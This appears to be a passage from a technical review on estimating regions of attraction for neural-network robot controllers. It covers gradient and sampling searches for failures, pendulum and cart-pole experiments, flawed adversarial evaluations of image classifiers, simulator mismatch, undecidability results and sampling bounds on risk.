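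Skipping the images when computing the gradient is riskier in a search for initial states, because it treats the torques as fixed when the starting state changes. For the pendulum, the gradient would still point roughly towards states where the rod leans and moves outward, which are hard to recover from because of gravity. But it would leave out how the network responds to a slightly different image, so it could not lead the search towards images that the network misreads.

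Shu and colleagues know of no systematic study of gradients that pass through both a simulator and a renderer. Both contact in the simulator and occlusion in the renderer can cause problems for such gradients.

### RADIUM: sampling many failures

*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) uses this combination to search for failures. A list of parameters $\phi$ describes everything uncertain about a scene, such as wind speed, the positions of obstacles or the actions of other cars. Once $\phi$ is fixed, the simulation is deterministic. A cost $J(\phi)$ measures how badly a rollout goes, and the rollout counts as a failure if its cost is above a threshold $J^*$.

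Their method does not look for the single worst case. It draws samples from a distribution that favours scenes that are both plausible and harmful:

$$p(\phi)\ \propto\ p_0(\phi)\,e^{-[J^*-J(\phi)]_+}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability density of the scene before any test, and $[\cdot]_+$ is a smoothed function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and levels off at $-1$ for very negative ones. A scene's weight falls exponentially the further it is from the failure threshold. Past the threshold, extra severity soon stops adding weight, so a mild but likely failure can outweigh a severe but improbable one.

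The sampler takes a step along the gradient of $\log p$, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the new scene by a rule that keeps the samples distributed according to $p$. Without the gradient term, it is an ordinary random walk and works with a black-box simulator. The cost's influence starts small and grows over the rounds, so that the samples spread out before they settle on particular failures. RADIUM also repairs the policy. Because a repaired network may fail in new places, RADIUM alternates between sampling failures and sampling changes to the network that avoid them.

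No existing simulator offered all the derivatives, so Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simulator and a basic renderer. Their timings allow a comparison with one-sided differences, whose cost the last column gives for rollouts run one after another:

| Camera task | Uncertain parameters | One rollout | One rollout with gradient | $n+1$ rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 4 | 0.0045 s | 0.0049 s | 0.023 s |
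| Drone among static obstacles | 12 | 0.39 s | 1.77 s | 5.1 s |
| Highway driving | 20 | 0.70 s | 1.72 s | 15 s |
| Road intersection | 30 | 2.22 s | 6.65 s | 69 s |

Backpropagation needs about a tenth as much computation at the intersection, but on the drone and driving tasks a gradient takes 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as a plain rollout. A search over a pendulum's two coordinates needs only three rollouts, so at these ratios a differentiable renderer would save little or no time.

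On the tasks without cameras, the gradient-based methods ended with lower failure rates than the gradient-free ones. With cameras, plain gradient search for the worst case did no better than a black-box method, and Dawson and colleagues suspect that this is because the gradients are poor at occlusions. The gradient-based version of RADIUM still did best on some camera tasks. Dawson and colleagues attribute this to its accept-or-reject rule, which can discard a large step caused by a bad gradient.

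They also tried a repaired driving policy on a one-tenth-scale model car. In 1,000 simulated scenes, the repair cut the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6%. On the physical car, failures fell from five in 20 trials (25%) to one in 20 (5%), but if the repair had made no difference, chance alone would split six failures at least this heavily in the repaired policy's favour about 9% of the time.

The theory covers fewer cases than the experiments. A theorem bounds the number of sampling steps by roughly the square of the number of parameters, but it requires that the cost be smooth, which rules out hard contact, and that the density $p_0$ fall off steeply enough far from its centre. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness is hard to verify in practice. The search also cannot find failures that the simulator does not model, such as a loose cable.

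RADIUM does not estimate an ROA, but one could adapt it by letting $\phi$ be the initial state, $J$ be $L_T$ and $p_0$ be a bell curve around the equilibrium. The samples would then tend to be failures close to the equilibrium, and the nearest failure would give an upper limit on the safe radius. $J$ would need rescaling first, because with $J^*=\delta=0.01$ the exponential factor is about 0.99 for a perfect recovery and at most 2.7 for a failure, which is too narrow a range to guide the sampler.

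### Later work splits in two directions

*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) shares two authors with the earlier RADIUM paper but relies on black-box tests. The method runs exhaustive simulations of an imperfect model, then uses a few trials on the real machine to learn which predicted failures are genuine. The paper applies it to a robot arm that pushes a block and to a small racing car.

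The 2026 method of Parashar and colleagues combines a few tests of the target system with many tests of a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator. A statistical model corrects the stand-in's results, and the program picks new tests that are likely to fail and unlike earlier ones. On driving, grasping and walking tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods did with the same number of tests on the target system. It needs few runs and no derivatives of the simulator or the renderer, so it suits photorealistic scenes that are slow to simulate. On the grasping task, which has 19 dimensions, the search used 110 runs of the stand-in, fewer than six one-sided finite-difference gradients would take. However, so few runs cannot cover 19 dimensions closely, and the method returns a list of failures with no estimate of a safe region.

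Other groups have continued to combine renderers with simulators. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects a differentiable renderer to a photorealistic simulator that is not differentiable, so that an attacker can optimise objects placed in the scene. *Tex3D* (2026) renders one object differentiably, pastes it onto an ordinary simulated background and adjusts its surface pattern until a robot policy fails. Both change the camera image but not the robot's starting state. *Splatting Physical Scenes* (2025) is closer to what an ROA search would need because it has derivatives through both the physics and the images, but it uses them to reconstruct real scenes from robot data.

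## What the published experiments measured

Havens and colleagues tested their search on a pendulum, a cart that balances one pole, a cart that balances two linked poles, and the cubic systems with a known ROA. They analysed each machine twice, once with a *state-feedback* policy, which receives the state directly, and once with a policy that receives camera images. They computed all their radii using the closed-form update with finite-difference gradients, even for the cubic systems, whose equations would have allowed backpropagation.

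| System | State variables | Candidate sets | $T$ | $\delta$ | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | ball, ellipse, diamond, box | not stated | not stated | plot of the true ROA |
| Cart with one pole | 4 | ball | 200 | 0.1 | plot of a slice of the true ROA |
| Cart with two poles | 6 | ball | not stated | not stated | none |
| Cubic systems | 2 to 1,000 | ball | 100 | 0.01 | exact formula |

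### Policies that read camera images

The images are in colour, measure 84 by 84 pixels, and come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated machines for testing reinforcement learning (*dm_control*, 2020). They pass through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and so respond to a shape wherever it appears. Each layer has 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels. A four-layer fully connected ReLU network then computes the action.

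Havens and colleagues describe this second network as having 1,024 neurons in one place and 256 hidden units in another. The two figures agree if each of its four layers has 256 units. For the pendulum, the filters and the connections between the layers alone would then have about 226,000 weights, roughly 200 times as many as the network of Yin and colleagues.

They trained these policies with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy together with a second network that predicts future reward. The algorithm also rewards some randomness so that the policy keeps exploring. They altered the training images too, following *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021). DrQ, the predecessor of that paper's algorithm, already combined soft actor-critic with a convolutional encoder and random image shifts, which discourage a network from relying on exact pixel positions.

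### The pendulum

The state-feedback test uses the pendulum and policy of Yin and colleagues, so its results can be compared with their provable ellipse. The gradient search found a ball and an ellipse that both contain the provable ellipse, and Havens and colleagues report that both have several times its area.

Part of this gap comes from the proof. It limits the angle to 0.73 radians, and its bounds also require the input to every first-layer unit to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The provable ellipse has to fit inside both limits, even if the pendulum recovers from far outside them.

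Comparing the estimates with the true ROA is more useful than comparing their sizes, because a larger estimate may be an over-estimate. Havens and colleagues drew the true ROA in the same plot as their estimates. They describe the estimates as often fairly tight, but don't report a radius or how much of the true ROA the estimates cover.

The equations of motion put a limit on the radius. At full torque, the motor can just hold the rod at 72 degrees, or 1.26 radians. Linearising the motion around that balance point gives the edge of the recoverable region as roughly

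$$\theta+\frac{q}{13.8}=1.26,$$

with a mirror image on the other side. No controller can save a rod that starts clearly beyond this edge, because the friction is too strong for the rod to gain height by swinging. A ball inside the ROA can therefore have a radius of at most about 1.25. Along the velocity axis the region reaches much further. A rod that starts upright could recover from about 17 radians per second, if the network uses the motor's full torque.

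The choice of shape matters so much here because the recoverable region is a steep band that extends about 14 times as far in velocity as in angle, and a plain ball misses most of it. Havens and colleagues also tried diamonds ($p=1$) and boxes ($p=\infty$) and searched for good scalings, which is easy in two dimensions. Both shapes improved significantly on the ball and the ellipse, especially the diamond, though the paper again shows the gain only in a plot. The closed-form update checks little more than a diamond's corners, but this is less of a risk for the pendulum because the band's edges are nearly straight.

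With camera images, the policy receives the last two frames, and the pendulum and motor are unchanged. Havens and colleagues report that the true ROA is similar to the one for state feedback and that the search gives very similar estimates. This is good evidence that searching over two numbers, the initial angle and velocity, still works when the policy takes 42,336 numbers as input. It is weaker evidence that the search can find failures caused by the camera, because the motor's limit sets the edge of the recoverable region for any policy that pushes hard enough in the right direction. Two competent policies should therefore have similar ROAs whatever their inputs. A harder test would use a policy that misreads the image in some small range of angles and velocities well inside that edge.

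### Carts with one pole and with two

In the cart-pole task, a motor moves a cart along a track, and the policy must use it to keep the pole on the cart upright. Havens and colleagues used the Control Suite's default parameters and limited the control action to 1. With one pole, the search gave a radius of 0.181 for the state-feedback policy and 0.283 for the image-based one. If the whole deviation is in the angle, these radii correspond to leans of about 10 and 16 degrees.

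Both balls are too large. Havens and colleagues plotted the slice of the true ROA in which the cart starts at rest in the centre of the track, and in both plots the ball contains starts outside the ROA. They suggest that the finite-horizon ROA may differ from the true one, or that local maxima may have trapped the search. A single rollout from any of these starts would distinguish the two causes, but they do not report this check. If $L_T$ exceeds $\delta$, the start fails the test and the search missed it, whereas if $L_T$ is below $\delta$, the start passes the test because of the choice of $T$ and $\delta$.

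With two poles, the radii shrink to 0.034 for state feedback and 0.077 for images. These correspond to leans of about 2 and 4 degrees if one pole accounts for the whole deviation. Havens and colleagues consider such small values reasonable because the system is very sensitive to its initial state. They trained the controller to balance from starts near the equilibrium, which may also help explain the small radii. They do not compare either estimate with the true ROA, which is hard to plot in six dimensions.

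With one pole, the image-based radius is 56% larger, which makes the volume six times as large in four dimensions. With two poles, the radius is more than twice as large, and the volume is about 135 times as large in six dimensions. These differences don't show that cameras help. The state contains everything that affects the machine's future, so the best possible state-feedback policy can recover from every initial state that any camera policy can.

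What the experiment compares is particular trained networks. Havens and colleagues themselves put the different shapes of the two true ROAs down to the way each policy is parameterised. Other cart-pole studies also found that results depend heavily on the policy:

- *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates three combinations of a policy and a cart-pole model for 40 seconds from each of 80,979 starts. The policy trained on a model of the laboratory machine was much more likely to stabilise the pole within the limits of the track than one trained on a simplified model.
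- In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025), which uses the Control Suite's cart-pole, a policy trained with one common algorithm (PPO) failed to stabilise the pole from some initial states.

The two radii may also be wrong by different amounts, since both one-pole estimates include initial states from which the controller fails. For the image-based policies, Havens and colleagues do not state how they filled in the missing earlier frames at the start of a rollout, and a different method could change the ROA.

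### A threshold wider than the estimates

For the cart with one pole, $\delta=0.1$ means that a rollout passes if it ends within $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.316$ of the equilibrium, which is larger than either estimated radius. Every start in the two balls already meets the threshold, so a controller that held each state where it began would pass.

Havens and colleagues state $\delta$ only for the one-pole cart. The last two columns of the table show how far from the equilibrium a passing rollout may end, as a multiple of the estimated radius. For two poles, these columns cover both values of $\delta$ that appear elsewhere in the experiments.

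| Poles and policy | Radius $\hat r$ | $\hat r^2$ | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, state feedback | 0.181 | 0.033 | 1.7 | not used |
| One, images | 0.283 | 0.080 | 1.1 | not used |
| Two, state feedback | 0.034 | 0.0012 | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| Two, images | 0.077 | 0.0059 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

With either value, a two-pole rollout can end further from the equilibrium than it began and still pass. The test requires a rollout that starts at the edge of the ball to end closer to the equilibrium only if $\delta$ is smaller than $\hat r^2$.

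The one-pole test accepts a final lean of 18 degrees. *From Pixels to Torques with Linear Feedback* (2024), which also balances a cart-pole from images, counts a run as a success only if the pole ends within 2 degrees of upright and the cart within half a pole length of the centre.

The loose threshold probably misses few outright falls, because a falling pole's lean grows exponentially and most falling poles will be far beyond 18 degrees by step 200. But it can miss slow failures. A cart that drifts slowly along its track, or a pole that swings a little wider each time, can pass at step 200 and fail later. Repeating the bisection with $\delta=0.001$ and a few longer horizons would show whether the radii depend on such cases.

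### Cubic systems in up to a thousand dimensions

The experiments on cubic systems tested how well the search works with many state variables. Havens and colleagues drew the matrix $M$ at random in 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 dimensions, ten times for each dimension up to 500 and once for 1,000. They compared each estimate with the exact radius, $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. The estimates tended to be slightly too large, by similar amounts across the dimensions. The case with 1,000 variables took less than four hours on a laptop. They note that sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions, has difficulty with this system above ten dimensions.

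They attribute the over-estimates to their choice of $\delta$, but the exact solution rules this out. A trajectory that starts 1% outside the ROA diverges to infinity by step 20, and one that starts one part in a million outside does so by step 66, well before $T=100$. These starts would fail any finite threshold, so a smaller $\delta$ would not remove the error.

Simulation error is also an unlikely cause. Havens and colleagues suggest simulating the system with the Runge–Kutta method, which computes each step from the right-hand side of the differential equation. The right-hand side is zero at the edge of the ROA, so a simulated step leaves the state in place, as the true motion does. Apart from rounding, the simulated system therefore has the same ROA as the true one.

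The remaining possible causes are the search and the code around it. The code can mishandle trajectories that diverge. Their final state may be computed as "not a number", and most programming languages evaluate "not a number is greater than $\delta$" as false, so the program would count a failure as a pass. But missed maxima are the more likely explanation, because they produce small over-estimates without any programming error. At a radius 2% too large, a search misses the failure if it ends in a mixture of directions whose average eigenvalue is more than about 4% below $\lambda_{\max}$. Large random matrices can have several eigenvalues this close to $\lambda_{\max}$, which slows the search as in the two-dimensional example. More iterations should therefore reduce the error.

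Despite these small errors, the gradient helps greatly in high dimensions. For example, if a system has 1,000 variables and $M$ has one eigenvalue of 4 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, the true radius is 0.5. At radius 0.6, which is 20% too large, a random point on the ball's surface lies outside the ROA with a probability below $10^{-190}$, so random sampling would almost never find a failure. From a typical random start, the closed-form update with exact gradients reaches a failing state in five updates, which takes about 5,000 rollouts if finite differences are used instead.

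The cubic systems are also unusually easy for such a search. Every trajectory moves along a straight line through the equilibrium, and the worst direction is an eigenvector that power iteration will find if it runs long enough. The systems have no neural network, torque limit or contact. The results show that a large number of variables alone does not make the method fail, but a robot with a thousand state variables could have many local maxima that these systems lack.

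### Untested conditions and later studies

All the experiments ran in simulation, so they did not test whether a controller's simulated ROA matches its ROA on a real machine. Others have begun to study this question for cart-poles. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a policy trained only in simulation balances a laboratory cart-pole. Its training episodes started with each of the four state variables within 0.08 of zero, to mimic starts in the laboratory. The corners of the box of starting states are 0.16 from the equilibrium, close to the 0.181 that Havens and colleagues found for their own state-feedback policy. Comparing simulated and physical failures near such a radius would test the estimate directly.

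Havens and colleagues kept the scene fixed and added no noise to the images. They did not repeat the training to see how much the radius varies between networks. They report the spread over repeated searches for the cubic systems, but only a single radius per policy for the machines.

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) trains networks to represent regions of attraction. In seven of its twelve reported runs, a final test found a counterexample, and the estimate had to be reduced. A further test drew a million samples for each of three cases and found one unsafe initial state per case inside the combined estimates.

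Later papers have studied similar machines without repeating the gradient search. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) analyses a pendulum with the same mass, length and friction, but a 1 Nm motor. Gravity's torque peaks at 0.74 Nm, so this motor can hold the rod at any angle, while a 0.7 Nm motor cannot. The size of that ROA therefore cannot be used to check the estimates for a 0.7 Nm motor.

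*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the camera experiments. Its method estimates ROAs from recorded image sequences and does not need to choose a starting state. It compresses each short sequence into two or three numbers, learns how they change over time, divides their range into cells and traces which cells lead to success. The paper tests the method on held-out trajectories from several simulated machines. *Precision* is the share of starts classed as recoverable that did recover, so a low value means an over-estimate. *Recall* is the share of recoverable starts that the method classed as recoverable.

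| Machine and controller | Numbers kept per sequence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linear state feedback | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| Pendulum, linear state feedback | 3 | 100% | 47% |
| Cart-pole, linear state feedback | 2 | 29% | 30% |
| Cart-pole, linear state feedback | 3 | 100% | 68% |
| Cart-pole, image-based network | 2 | 73% | 14% |
| Cart-pole, image-based network | 3 | 99% | 73% |

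A single design choice thus determines whether most of the initial states that the method accepts for the pendulum lead to failure or none do. Havens and colleagues do not report precision, recall or any equivalent measure for the pendulum and cart-pole estimates, so the two methods cannot be ranked from the published results.

Aladin and colleagues also tested noisy images, using a simulated humanoid that has to get up. With three numbers per sequence, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 to 0.30, even though they had retrained the model on noisy images. They attribute the drop to the part of their model that reconstructs the images. The gradient search does not reconstruct images, but fresh noise in each rollout would disturb its finite differences.

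## What a search can miss, and what can be said about the risk

Havens and colleagues report two balls for the cart with one pole. Their search found no failure in either, yet both contain initial states outside the true ROA. A single initial state that never converges refutes a candidate set, however the search found it. Confirming the set requires finding the global maximum of $L_T$, and Havens and colleagues acknowledge that there is no strong guarantee of doing so in a non-concave problem. A search that finds no failure therefore does not prove that the set lies inside the ROA. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

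### Slow convergence and real failure

A rollout that ends with $L_T>\delta$ has failed the finite-horizon test, but the trajectory may still converge later. Running it for longer identifies many of these slow cases. Even if the state is still far from the equilibrium after ten times as many steps, it might return later, so to refute convergence we need a reason why the trajectory cannot return.

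Such a reason is often easy to find. In the cubic systems, $x^\top Mx$ keeps growing once it exceeds 1. For a fallen pendulum, the resting position near 108 degrees is a stable equilibrium as long as the network keeps commanding full torque there, so a rod that comes close enough to it stays there. A deterministic closed loop that returns exactly to an earlier state repeats the same cycle forever. If the policy has memory, the stored observations and actions must match too. A cart that runs into the end of its track has failed in practice.

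Some rollouts remain undecided after all of these checks, such as one in which the pole swings back and forth with an amplitude that barely changes. An engineer who wants an inner estimate can count them as failures and accept a smaller set, but someone who wants to refute a published estimate cannot, because those rollouts might still converge.

### Failures that the gradient does not point to

A search that starts exactly on an axis of a cubic system can get stuck at the best state on the circle, but a random start avoids this. Misses caused by narrow pockets of failing states are harder to prevent.

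Suppose a policy processes the camera image incorrectly in a small pocket of angles and velocities, so that states in the pocket fail while all nearby states recover. Outside the pocket, $L_T$ measures the small distance that remains after a successful recovery. Its gradient points towards states that recover slightly less completely, which may lie in the opposite direction from the pocket. The search then finds the pocket only if it starts there or lands there by chance.

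The chance shrinks quickly as the number of state variables grows. The table assumes a ball as the candidate set and a pocket that covers every direction within 10 degrees of a given one:

| State variables | Share of random starts in the pocket | Chance that 100 starts all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 18 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1 in 890 | 89% |
| 6 | 1 in 37,000 | 99.7% |

A gradient search does better than this only if the pocket affects $L_T$ beyond its own edge. A longer horizon shrinks the region where the pocket has this effect, because gradients inside the ROA shrink as $T$ grows. One could search with a short horizon first, then continue from the resulting states with the full horizon. The final verdict must also be based on the full horizon.

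The closed-form update divides zero by zero when the computed gradient is exactly zero. A program that does not check for this may report that it found no failure.

### How weak attacks made classifiers look strong

Research on image classifiers has a long record of such mistakes. Many researchers have proposed *defences*, changes to a classifier meant to make it resist adversarial examples. They test a defence by attacking it and report the *robust accuracy*, the share of test images the classifier still gets right. A weaker attack leaves more of these images correctly classified, which makes the defence look better.

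Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the tests of seven published defences, looked for faults in the attacks and corrected them. They used 100 test images per defence:

| Defence | Main faults in the attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | gradients too unstable to compute | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | noisy loss; successes discarded | 67% | 9% |
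| Random input transformations | random outputs; successes discarded | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | only 10 PGD steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | too few steps, tiny gradients | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | attack computed without the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | search trapped or unfinished | 75% | 3% |

At least one defence has some value despite the low figures. A classifier trained on adversarial examples kept a robust accuracy of 48%, and the checks found no fault in the attack on it.

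Several of these faults can also occur in an ROA search. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of a run, even if an earlier image had fooled the classifier. An ROA search can lose a failure in the same way when an update moves from a failing state back to a recoverable one. Keeping the largest $L_T$ found across all rollouts prevents this.

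To detect runs that stop too early, they track the best loss so far and raise a warning if the last ten iterations contributed at least 1% of its total change. $L_T$ can vary over dozens of orders of magnitude, so this check makes more sense for its logarithm. They also sample 100 points within 0.001 of an image and raise a warning if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. The stepwise response of a camera controller or the steep changes of $L_T$ near the edge of an ROA could trigger this warning even when nothing is wrong.

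The JPEG case resembles a search on a simplified simulator, for example one with softened contacts. The attack fooled the classifier without compression, but most of its images failed to do so once compression was restored. A search can likewise find failures that exist only in the simplified simulator and miss failures in the full one. The states it finds are useful starting points, but the search should continue on the full simulator.

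Another check removes the limit on the size of the change. The attacker can then turn the image into any other, including one of a different class, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Six further defences, all from recent papers, failed this check. For five of them, the unlimited attack got stuck on two to five of ten images, and for the sixth it got stuck on all ten. For the pendulum, one can run the search on a ball of radius 1.5, which certainly contains failing states. The search should start from states that recover, because a random start on such a large ball may fail immediately, which would not test the search.

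It also helps to search with several objectives. Pintor and colleagues ran the same attack algorithm with two loss functions, and neither was reliable against both defenses. Against defensive distillation, the first loss left a robust accuracy of 99% and the second left 0%. Against the detector, the first left 3% and the second left 68%.

For an ROA, the search can use the sum of squared distances over the whole rollout instead of $L_T$. In the squaring loop with $T=9$, the gradient of $L_T$ at 0.5 is about $10^{-305}$, while the gradient of the sum is about 1.56. But the sum can steer the search towards states that swing widely and then recover, so $L_T$ should still be the test for whether a state fails. Taking the logarithm of $L_T$ makes small gradients larger for the PGD update but does not change the closed-form update.

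A search without gradients can reveal that a gradient search is broken. RobustBench, a public benchmark of classifier defences, flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if a black-box attack does better than the gradient-based ones. Pintor and colleagues caution that this misses some flawed evaluations, since black-box attacks have their own difficulties. The check suits the pendulum, for which 10,000 random rollouts cover the candidate set densely. With a thousand state variables, random sampling would almost never find a failure, so finding none would be little evidence that the gradient search works.

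Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when none of their checks finds a problem. A missed failure also matters more for an ROA estimate than for robust accuracy, which is an average over many images. Missing one adversarial example among 100 images changes robust accuracy by one percentage point, but the radius of an ROA estimate depends on the nearest failure, so missing that one state can double the radius.

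### When the simulator is wrong

Even a perfect search tests only the simulated closed loop. If the model is inaccurate, the real machine may fail from states where the simulated one recovers, or vice versa. A simulated failure therefore refutes a claim about the real machine only after someone reproduces it on that machine.

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran measured how much the choice of model matters for a cart that balances one pole. They trained one policy on a detailed model of their laboratory machine and another on a linear model that leaves out friction. Both policies are small ReLU networks with hidden layers of 36 and 10 units. They then simulated three combinations from the same 80,979 initial states:

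| Policy trained on | Simulated on | Successful starts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear model | linear model | 26,583 | 33% |
| linear model | laboratory model | 16,318 | 20% |
| laboratory model | laboratory model | 46,178 | 57% |

The first two rows use the same policy and the same starts, so the 39% drop in successes is due to the model alone. An engineer who estimated the ROA on the linear model would have accepted thousands of states that fail on the more accurate one. The totals do not show how many states changed from success to failure and how many changed the other way.

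These shares do not measure the volume of an ROA. Xu and Tran began with 5,000 uniform samples from a box that allowed cart speeds of up to 10 metres per second and angular velocities of up to 10 radians per second. They considered this too few, so they added samples in growing neighbourhoods around earlier successes. The shares therefore depend on where those successes were and how far the neighbourhoods grew. If most of the neighbourhoods were centred on successes of the policy trained on the laboratory model, the sample also favours that policy. Xu and Tran sampled sparsely near the equilibrium because they assumed that states surrounded by stable states are also stable. This would miss a pocket of unstable states there.

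Their definition of success also differs from convergence. The pole had to stay within 0.05 radians of upright during the last second of a 40-second run, and the cart had to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre throughout. A cart that starts at the centre moving at 10 metres per second therefore fails after about 0.02 seconds, even if it would later return, while coming to rest 0.1 metres off centre counts as a success.

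Tests on the physical machine showed an even larger gap. In simulation with the laboratory model, the policy trained on the linear model kept the pole up, although the cart moved slightly beyond the 0.2-metre limit. On the machine, it failed in three of five runs, twice within about five seconds. In the other two it held the pole up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy trained on the laboratory model balanced the pole and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. The runs are few, but they suggest that simulation with the laboratory model also overestimated how well the first policy would work.

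Xu and Tran suspect that the cart's friction is one of the main reasons. They ranked 12 model parameters by influence on the closed loop, and friction came fifth for the policy trained without it and ninth for the other policy. An ROA search could vary such parameters along with the initial state, within separate limits. For this cart, the search would have 16 coordinates and need 17 rollouts per one-sided gradient. It could then find combinations of an initial state and slightly different parameters that lead to failure.

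### Why no algorithm settles every case

With a perfect model and unlimited computing time, one might still hope for a program that always determines whether a set lies in the ROA. For some simple classes of systems, no such program can exist. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, study systems of the form

$$x(t+1)=\mathrm{sat}(A\,x(t)),$$

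where $A$ is a matrix of rational numbers and sat cuts every component to the range from −1 to 1. A system is *globally asymptotically stable* if its equilibrium is asymptotically stable and its ROA contains every state. Blondel and colleagues prove that this property is *undecidable*: no algorithm can take any such matrix, always finish and always give the right answer. They prove the same for global convergence, which drops the requirement that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it.

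This result applies to the candidate sets of an ROA search. After one step, every trajectory is inside the box $[-1,1]^n$, so all states converge if and only if all states in the box do. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every $A$ whether this box lies in the ROA.

Korda carried the result over to neural-network controllers in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021). Two ReLU units are enough to reproduce the saturation of one component:

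$$\mathrm{sat}(v)=\mathrm{ReLU}(v+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)-1.$$

A network with $2n$ units can therefore compute $\mathrm{sat}(Ax)$. If the machine's next state is the network's output, $x(t+1)=u(t)$, the closed loop is a saturated linear system. An algorithm that decided stability for all linear machines with ReLU controllers would also decide it for all saturated linear systems, which no algorithm can do.

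Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, extends the result to *model predictive control* (MPC), in which the controller solves a small optimisation problem at every step to choose its action. Take the machine $x(t+1)=2Ax(t)+u(t)$ and a controller that looks one step ahead. It chooses the next state $z$ from the box $[-1,1]^n$ so as to minimise the squared lengths of the action and the next state:

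$$\|z-2Ax\|^2+\|z\|^2=2\|z-Ax\|^2+2\|Ax\|^2.$$

The last term does not depend on $z$, so the best choice is $\mathrm{sat}(Ax)$, the point of the box nearest to $Ax$. The closed loop is again a saturated linear system. Löfberg uses another construction to show that the problem remains undecidable with only three state variables and six inputs. The case of a machine with few state variables and a single input is still open.

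The problem also arises with smooth equations. In 1976, Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide the stability of an equilibrium when the equations of motion are polynomials with rational coefficients. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proves that no algorithm can do this for Lyapunov stability, which requires only that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it. This is true even for systems with only five state variables. Korda obtained the results with two AI models, and a computer-checked proof accompanies the main theorem.

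The proof builds equations of motion that simulate a computer program for a limited number of steps. Whenever the program reaches the limit, the simulation restarts it with a limit one step larger, and each restart multiplies the state's distance from the equilibrium by a roughly fixed factor. If the program eventually halts, the restarts end and the total growth stays bounded, so the equilibrium is stable. If the program runs forever, the growth has no bound, so the equilibrium is unstable. An algorithm that decides stability would therefore also decide which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

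*Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) shows that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for equations whose terms all have the same degree, for every odd degree from three upwards, if there are enough state variables. But a program can confirm every stable case, because each stable system in this class has a Lyapunov function of a particular algebraic form, and the program can test one degree after another until it finds one. For an unstable system, the program runs forever.

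This is the opposite of a simulation search, where failures seem easy to confirm. No procedure can confirm every unstable system in this class, because a finite rollout does not show that a trajectory will never converge. Convergence can be ruled out on other grounds when a pendulum has fallen or a cart has reached the end of its track, but such grounds are not always available.

Undecidability means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every member of a class, so a general method that is never wrong must sometimes answer "don't know" or run forever. Any fixed set of sound proof rules also leaves the question open for some member. This does not show that stability is impossible to prove for a particular pendulum with a particular network. Löfberg notes that engineers can still design controllers that are stable by construction, or verify a given controller through conditions that are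 sufficient but not necessary. Some subclasses are easy. For linear MPC with a quadratic cost and no constraints, the eigenvalues of one matrix determine stability.

The finite-horizon test, with fixed $T$ and $\delta$, is decidable for saturated linear systems. At each step, saturation either limits a component from above, limits it from below or leaves it unchanged. With $n$ state variables, this gives at most $3^{nT}$ patterns over $T$ steps, and within each pattern the final state is a linear function of the initial state plus a constant. A program could check every pattern, but for two state variables and $T=100$ there are up to about $10^{95}$. When a gradient search misses a maximum at a fixed horizon in such a system, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation.

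### What independent random draws add

Random sampling can at least put a number on the remaining risk. Fix a candidate set and a probability distribution over it, and let $\varepsilon$ be a failure probability that one wants to rule out. If a random initial state fails with probability $\varepsilon$ or more, $N$ independent draws all succeed with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this equal to a small number $\beta$ gives

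$$N=\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$, the formula gives 13,809 draws. If none of them fails, one can state with confidence $1-10^{-6}$ that the failure probability is below 0.001. The required number of draws does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ raises the number of draws to about 13.8 million.

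A pocket of failures that is unlikely to be sampled can still be wide. In two dimensions, a round pocket that fills 0.1% of a ball has 3% of the ball's radius, but in six dimensions it has 32%. If such a pocket touches the edge of a six-dimensional ball from inside, the largest failure-free ball with the same centre has at most 37% of the radius that passed the sampling test.

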